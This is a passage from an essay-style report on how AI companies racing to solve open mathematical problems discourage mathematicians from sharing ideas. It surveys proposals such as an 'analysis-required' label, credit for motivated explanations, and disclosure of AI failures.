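Collaborative projects that publish a list of remaining tasks are especially exposed. Silicon Reckoner's *this years nasem meeting* recounts an earlier quarrel over the startup Math Inc. Jeremy Avigad said at a meeting that the company's behavior was bad for both the company and mathematics. The philosopher Fenner Tanswell used the incident as a model for a worst case in which people can no longer contribute to collective projects because rival companies' AI agents quickly finish any open ones.

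### Students, postdocs and Buckmaster's essay

Tao told Bumiller that senior academics like himself are less threatened than people starting out. If someone else solves the problem they are working on first, a tenured professor has wasted some time, but a postdoc may have lost the result that would have led to a job.

Some students are already reconsidering academic careers. In *What should we tell our students?*, Lozano-Robledo (2026) quotes an undergraduate who once wanted an academic career in pure mathematics and is now "at an utter loss". He has received other messages like it and stresses that students are making decisions now. He advises them to keep calm and carry on studying. Gireeja Ranade, who teaches electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley, writes in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem* (2026) that many undergraduates from the lab who would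 once have applied for doctoral programs now prefer to go straight into industry. This is one lab, and the appeal of jobs in AI may explain the change as much as the fear of being beaten to a theorem.

In *Letter to young mathematicians*, Slijepcevic (2026) tells the same students that they are living through "creative destruction", in which a new way of creating value replaces an old one. He thinks mathematicians are better placed and more needed than ever. As a professor in Zagreb who also heads a company, he can see openings outside universities that many professors cannot. But he is writing about careers in general, and he doesn't give a doctoral student a reason to describe an unfinished idea to a room of strangers.

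In October, Tristan Buckmaster, who had himself been raced to a result, took the students' side in *Mathematics is a subject for the young* (Buckmaster, 2026). He argues that today's graduate students and postdocs will shape the future of mathematics, and that older mathematicians have a duty to protect these younger researchers' ideas and recognize their contributions. He thinks the race to be first with a famous problem is over. The chess computer Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine that the public could not use, but a phone now plays far better chess. He expects searches on the scale of OpenAI's to become similarly affordable.

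Buckmaster asked readers to imagine that a machine had certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and argued that mathematicians would still have to ask why the hypothesis is true. Thirty days later his collaborator Levent Alpöge posted such a proof, and mathematicians now have to ask that question.

He complains that the companies compete against their own customers, with unlimited resources and models the customers cannot use. He writes that they also "strip mine" mathematicians' data, including unpublished work, private notes and grant applications. Buckmaster has not shown that any particular idea of his leaked this way. *Two dire warnings* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a post on X in which Mark Chen of OpenAI repeated the company's denial that anyone had looked at user data for Navier–Stokes. Chen added that OpenAI does use de-identified data to improve its products, as "every LLM company"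 does.

A mathematician who keeps a problem from all her colleagues could still pass it to a company by asking a chatbot for help, because removing her name from the chat does not remove the idea. Companies can fix this more easily than any other problem in the dispute. By default, OpenAI already does not train on chats from participants in its free program for academics. It could do the same for every researcher and have an outside auditor confirm it.

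Buckmaster wants more than that: stricter regulation, open models with independent funding, and credit based on exposition, collaboration and new methods rather than speed or journal prestige (Alonso, 2026, *Review of «Mathematics is a subject for the young»*). Open models would protect users' data and give a student in a poor department the same tools as everyone else. They would also let anyone in the audience at a talk run a search that night, which could raise q in the example above. The change in credit should therefore accompany open models.

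### What biology did about scooping

Auffinger has spent much of the past decade talking to biologists, and he describes biology as a field where the conditions mathematicians fear are normal. New instruments can create or end an area of research within years. They produce valuable data, and researchers often have an incentive to keep discoveries private until the final product is complete. Biology still makes progress, which suggests that mathematics could survive a more secretive culture, though it would be slower and lonelier for anyone outside a large group.

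Biologists have also deliberately changed those incentives. Under the Bermuda Principles, laboratories in the Human Genome Project were expected to make their DNA sequences public quickly, even though others might then publish the analysis first. The later Fort Lauderdale Agreement was meant to balance openness with recognition for the people who produced the data, and it also gave responsibilities to data users and funding agencies.

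Auffinger doesn't know what the right equivalent for mathematics would be. One possibility is a public register where a mathematician posts a question and a plan of attack, and everyone else agrees to leave the main problem alone for, say, a year, though they can still comment. Funding agencies backed the biologists' rules and could refuse grants to people who broke them, but AI companies don't depend on mathematics grants. A register would also attract people who claim problems they have no realistic chance of solving, so someone would have to decide whose plan is good enough.

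The genome project's data also differ from an open problem because a hundred laboratories can use the same DNA sequence, but only one person or machine can solve a problem first.

A sealed record is easier to arrange. First Proof published its questions along with encrypted proofs, which Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* reported would be decrypted just before midnight on February 13. A mathematician with a half-finished argument could publish it in encrypted form and later prove that she had the idea by that date. This might have settled some arguments about priority in September. A sealed file protects credit, but nobody can comment on it, so most of the benefit of sharing is lost.

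### A label for problems that need an explanation

Tao's most specific proposal is to mark some problems "analysis-required", meaning that an answer would get little credit unless it came with reasoning that sheds light on related problems. Companies could still work on these problems, whereas he considers an outright ban on AI solvers hard to enforce. If the label worked, companies would have less reason to chase rumors, and mathematicians could announce problems more safely.

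Erdős problem 728 shows the difference between the two kinds of answer. Let C(n, r) be the number of ways to choose r things from n. In one version of the problem, the question is whether C(m + k, k) can divide C(2m, m) for infinitely many m, with k as large as a fixed multiple of log m. For k = 2, the division works when m = 3, because C(5, 2) = 10 divides C(6, 3) = 20, but fails when m = 4, because C(6, 2) = 15 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70.

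**A bare answer** is a "yes" with a Lean file. Mathematicians received something close to this in January, because the first proofs for this problem existed only in Lean. They learned that such m exist, which most of them could have guessed.

A qualifying answer would explain where the factors come from. Ernst Kummer showed in the nineteenth century that the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is written as 12 in base 3, and adding 12 to itself produces two carries, so 3 divides C(10, 5) = 252 exactly twice. When a typical large number is added to itself, about half its digits produce a carry, so C(2m, m) is usually divisible by each small prime many times. The same rule works for C(m + k, k), but the carries come from adding k to m, and there are usually few of them because k has very few digits. Primes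 larger than 2k are not a problem, because if one divides C(m + k, k), the last digits of m are large enough to produce the carries needed when m is added to itself.

This is only an outline, and a full proof has to find a single m that works for all the small primes. But a reader can see why the answer is yes, expect it to hold for most m, and ask how fast k can grow before there are too few carries. The explanation should also include what was already known. Tao noted that Carl Pomerance soon released a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve the problem. A specialist could learn more from that connection than from the answer alone.

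Journals already ask human authors for something similar. Huiberts points out that if a paper doesn't explain which steps are new, journals send it back for revision and conferences reject it. The label would extend this rule to results that companies announce on their own websites, and a site like Bloom's could start using it immediately.

The label would fail if nobody outside mathematics respected it, because a newspaper would report the bare answer anyway and the problem would feel finished. Bessis (2026), a mathematician who left the field, describes doing this kind of damage himself. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, he recalls adding what he considers his best theorem to the last slide of his last invited conference talk, as a one-line informal remark without a proof. He hoped a young mathematician would develop it. Instead, without any use of AI, he "had killed the incentive for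 anyone to write it up" by claiming the result.

### A contest for insights, and "Math 2.0"

On September 5 Tao (2026) suggested that AI companies compete to be first to announce a new mathematical insight rather than first to solve an open problem. OpenAI had not yet announced the Navier–Stokes proof that its agents found that same day.

The proposal is one sentence long and has no rules or judges. A contest would need people to decide whether an idea is new and whether it is useful. Usefulness can take decades to judge, as Tao has argued about Kepler's law. A panel could wait five years and give the prize to the idea that other mathematicians had used most. That would be a fairer test, but companies that release a new model every few months are unlikely to organize their work around it.

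People trained AI to write proofs by using problems as a benchmark. Ranade's essay predicts that they will next create benchmarks for asking good questions and giving clear explanations, and that AI will then master those tasks too. That would make Tao's contest a success, since mathematicians would get insights they could use, but it wouldn't help a student who needs something to discover.

Tao set out a broader plan in a public lecture at Caltech on October 9. He had planned the talk more than a year earlier under the title "Machine Assisted Proof", but it changed a good deal after the summer's events. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) blames the current state of the subject on an "excessive emphasis" on solving open problems automatically. Under Math 2.0, people would use AI to sustain the mathematical community and keep mathematical understanding involved in real-world applications.

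At Harvard in November, he compared present-day mathematics to medicine based only on case studies, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics*. With AI, mathematicians could try one method on a thousand problems and measure how often it works, as doctors test a drug on a thousand patients. Doing that by hand, he joked, would take a thousand graduate students.

In a trial like this, failures are as useful as successes, and no single problem is worth stealing. If a method works on 300 of 1,000 problems and someone else has already solved 20 of them, the researchers still learn almost as much about when the method works. But somebody has to supply the problems, and if mathematicians have become secretive by then, the only large collections will be old lists and whatever the companies hold.

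At Harvard, Tao also sounded calmer about the supply of problems than he had in September. "Mathematics is infinite," he said, and there would still be a frontier. He had already granted in his September thread that there are infinitely many problems, so he was not retracting his claim that good ones are scarce. But the remark was more hopeful than his complaint that AI has no clear frontier. By late November he was angry at the companies again. *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he told the podcast Hard Fork that they were sitting on a pile of "toxic waste" and doing "minimal cleanup". He called for "Big Math", done by large teams of people and AI systems. Mathematicians on such teams could share ideas freely with each other, but a junior member might find it hard to show a hiring committee which part of the work was hers.

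### Credit for the person who explains

Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities reward a new and compelling "motivated explanation" much as they have rewarded proofs of open problems. He uses the term for any work that mainly answers the question "how would you think of that?", including work that only specialists can follow.

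He contrasts a motivated explanation with a proof, which usually starts with definitions and in which every statement must be correct. In a motivated explanation, the author can wait to give a definition until the reader has seen the problem it solves, and can begin with a simple idea that turns out to be wrong and then repair it. The author also has to show why the theorem was the right one to ask about. The outline for problem 728 above is not quite a motivated explanation, because it introduces Kummer's rule without showing how anyone would think of counting carries.

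This proposal bears directly on secrecy, because two people can explain the same theorem well and being second is no disaster. In the opening example, announcing was worth 2 points and keeping quiet was worth 3 once a company was searching whatever it heard about. Now give the mathematician x points for explaining the result if the company beats her to it, which happens 60% of the time:

```
2 + 0.6x > 3   when   x > 1.67
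```

So an explanation needs to be worth only about a sixth as much as the first proof for sharing to be the better choice again. She is also well placed to write the explanation because she has already thought about the problem.

Sanderson admits that there will never be a proof checker for motivated explanations. He suggests asking instead whether the reader can tell where each new idea came from, which he considers close enough to a yes-or-no question to be practical. Committees would still disagree, and they have little practice at judging this. Sanderson cites Timothy Gowers, who spent about half his working time for about five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a guide to the whole subject. Gowers said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without a Fields Medal. A postdoc who did the same today would be taking a serious risk.

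AI may also learn to explain well, as Ranade expects. In November Tao still thought it could not write a good textbook. If it becomes able to, there will be the same problem with credit for explanations as with credit for proofs.

Others want to weaken the link between a mathematician's worth and her results. Etingof and Gerovitch expect AI to push mathematicians away from an "ownership culture" centered on priority and publication records. In *Egoless Mathematics in the AI Era*, Karthik, Sahai and Xue (2026) suggest that mathematicians may have tied the value of their work too closely to producing results and showing individual ability. Mathematicians who don't mind being beaten to a result have less reason to keep problems to themselves. Tenured professors can adopt this attitude now, but job applicants could hurt their chances by adopting it before hiring committees do.

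### Publishing what the models could not do

Tao complains that companies hide their failures. They could fix this without any change in how mathematicians think. For each problem it failed to solve, a company would publish the date, the model, the budget and the point where the attempt got stuck. A student could then avoid problems that a model had nearly solved, and a specialist might see how to get past the obstacle.

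Companies have been reluctant to share full records of their work, even on problems designed for them. After the first round of First Proof, the reporter Joseph Howlett said in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* that outsiders could not see some companies' full transcripts. A full record would also show competitors how a company runs its models.

Information about AI failures goes out of date quickly. Several of the Erdős problems that GPT‑6 Astra failed to solve in repeated attempts were solved within eight weeks. A list of near misses would also help any other company looking for an easy success. Publishing failures would help mathematicians judge what AI can do, but changing how credit is given would do more to make them feel safe about sharing problems.

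### What anyone has adopted

No journal, problem site or learned society is known to have adopted the label, the contest or formal credit for motivated explanations. The nearest steps are partial, and some of them came before the proposals:

| Proposal | Nearest step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Analysis-required label | Journals already expect human authors to explain what is new |
| Contest for insights | None known |
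| Credit for explanations | The Harvard summit recommended changes in hiring, and OpenAI pledged $5 million for mathematicians who review AI-generated research |
| Disclosure of failures | Anthropic published 650 failed ideas on the Riemann hypothesis in August; OpenAI gave a total of problems tried in October |
| Protection of unpublished ideas | OpenAI does not train on data from its free academic program by default |

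EconoTimes reports that the $5 million comes with AI tools and computing resources from both OpenAI and Anthropic for researchers who receive foundation support. This helps people explain results the companies already have, but it doesn't pay anyone to pose good questions in public.

Learned societies have mostly held meetings and written reports. In September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society asked its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI "emergency". They got a conference, which Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubts was the response they had in mind. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* describes a packed meeting at the society, convened by Ben Green and Jon Keating of Oxford to discuss how mathematicians should respond. More than 750 people followed online. Green told the audience that a golden age was possible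 but much of what they valued was under threat.

The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a report in October. Its priorities include education and skills, independent verification and access to AI, according to the announcement quoted in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026). The academy also lists "identifying promising questions" among the things people will still have to do. Mathematicians will need some way to get credit for those questions if they are to announce them before they have the answers.
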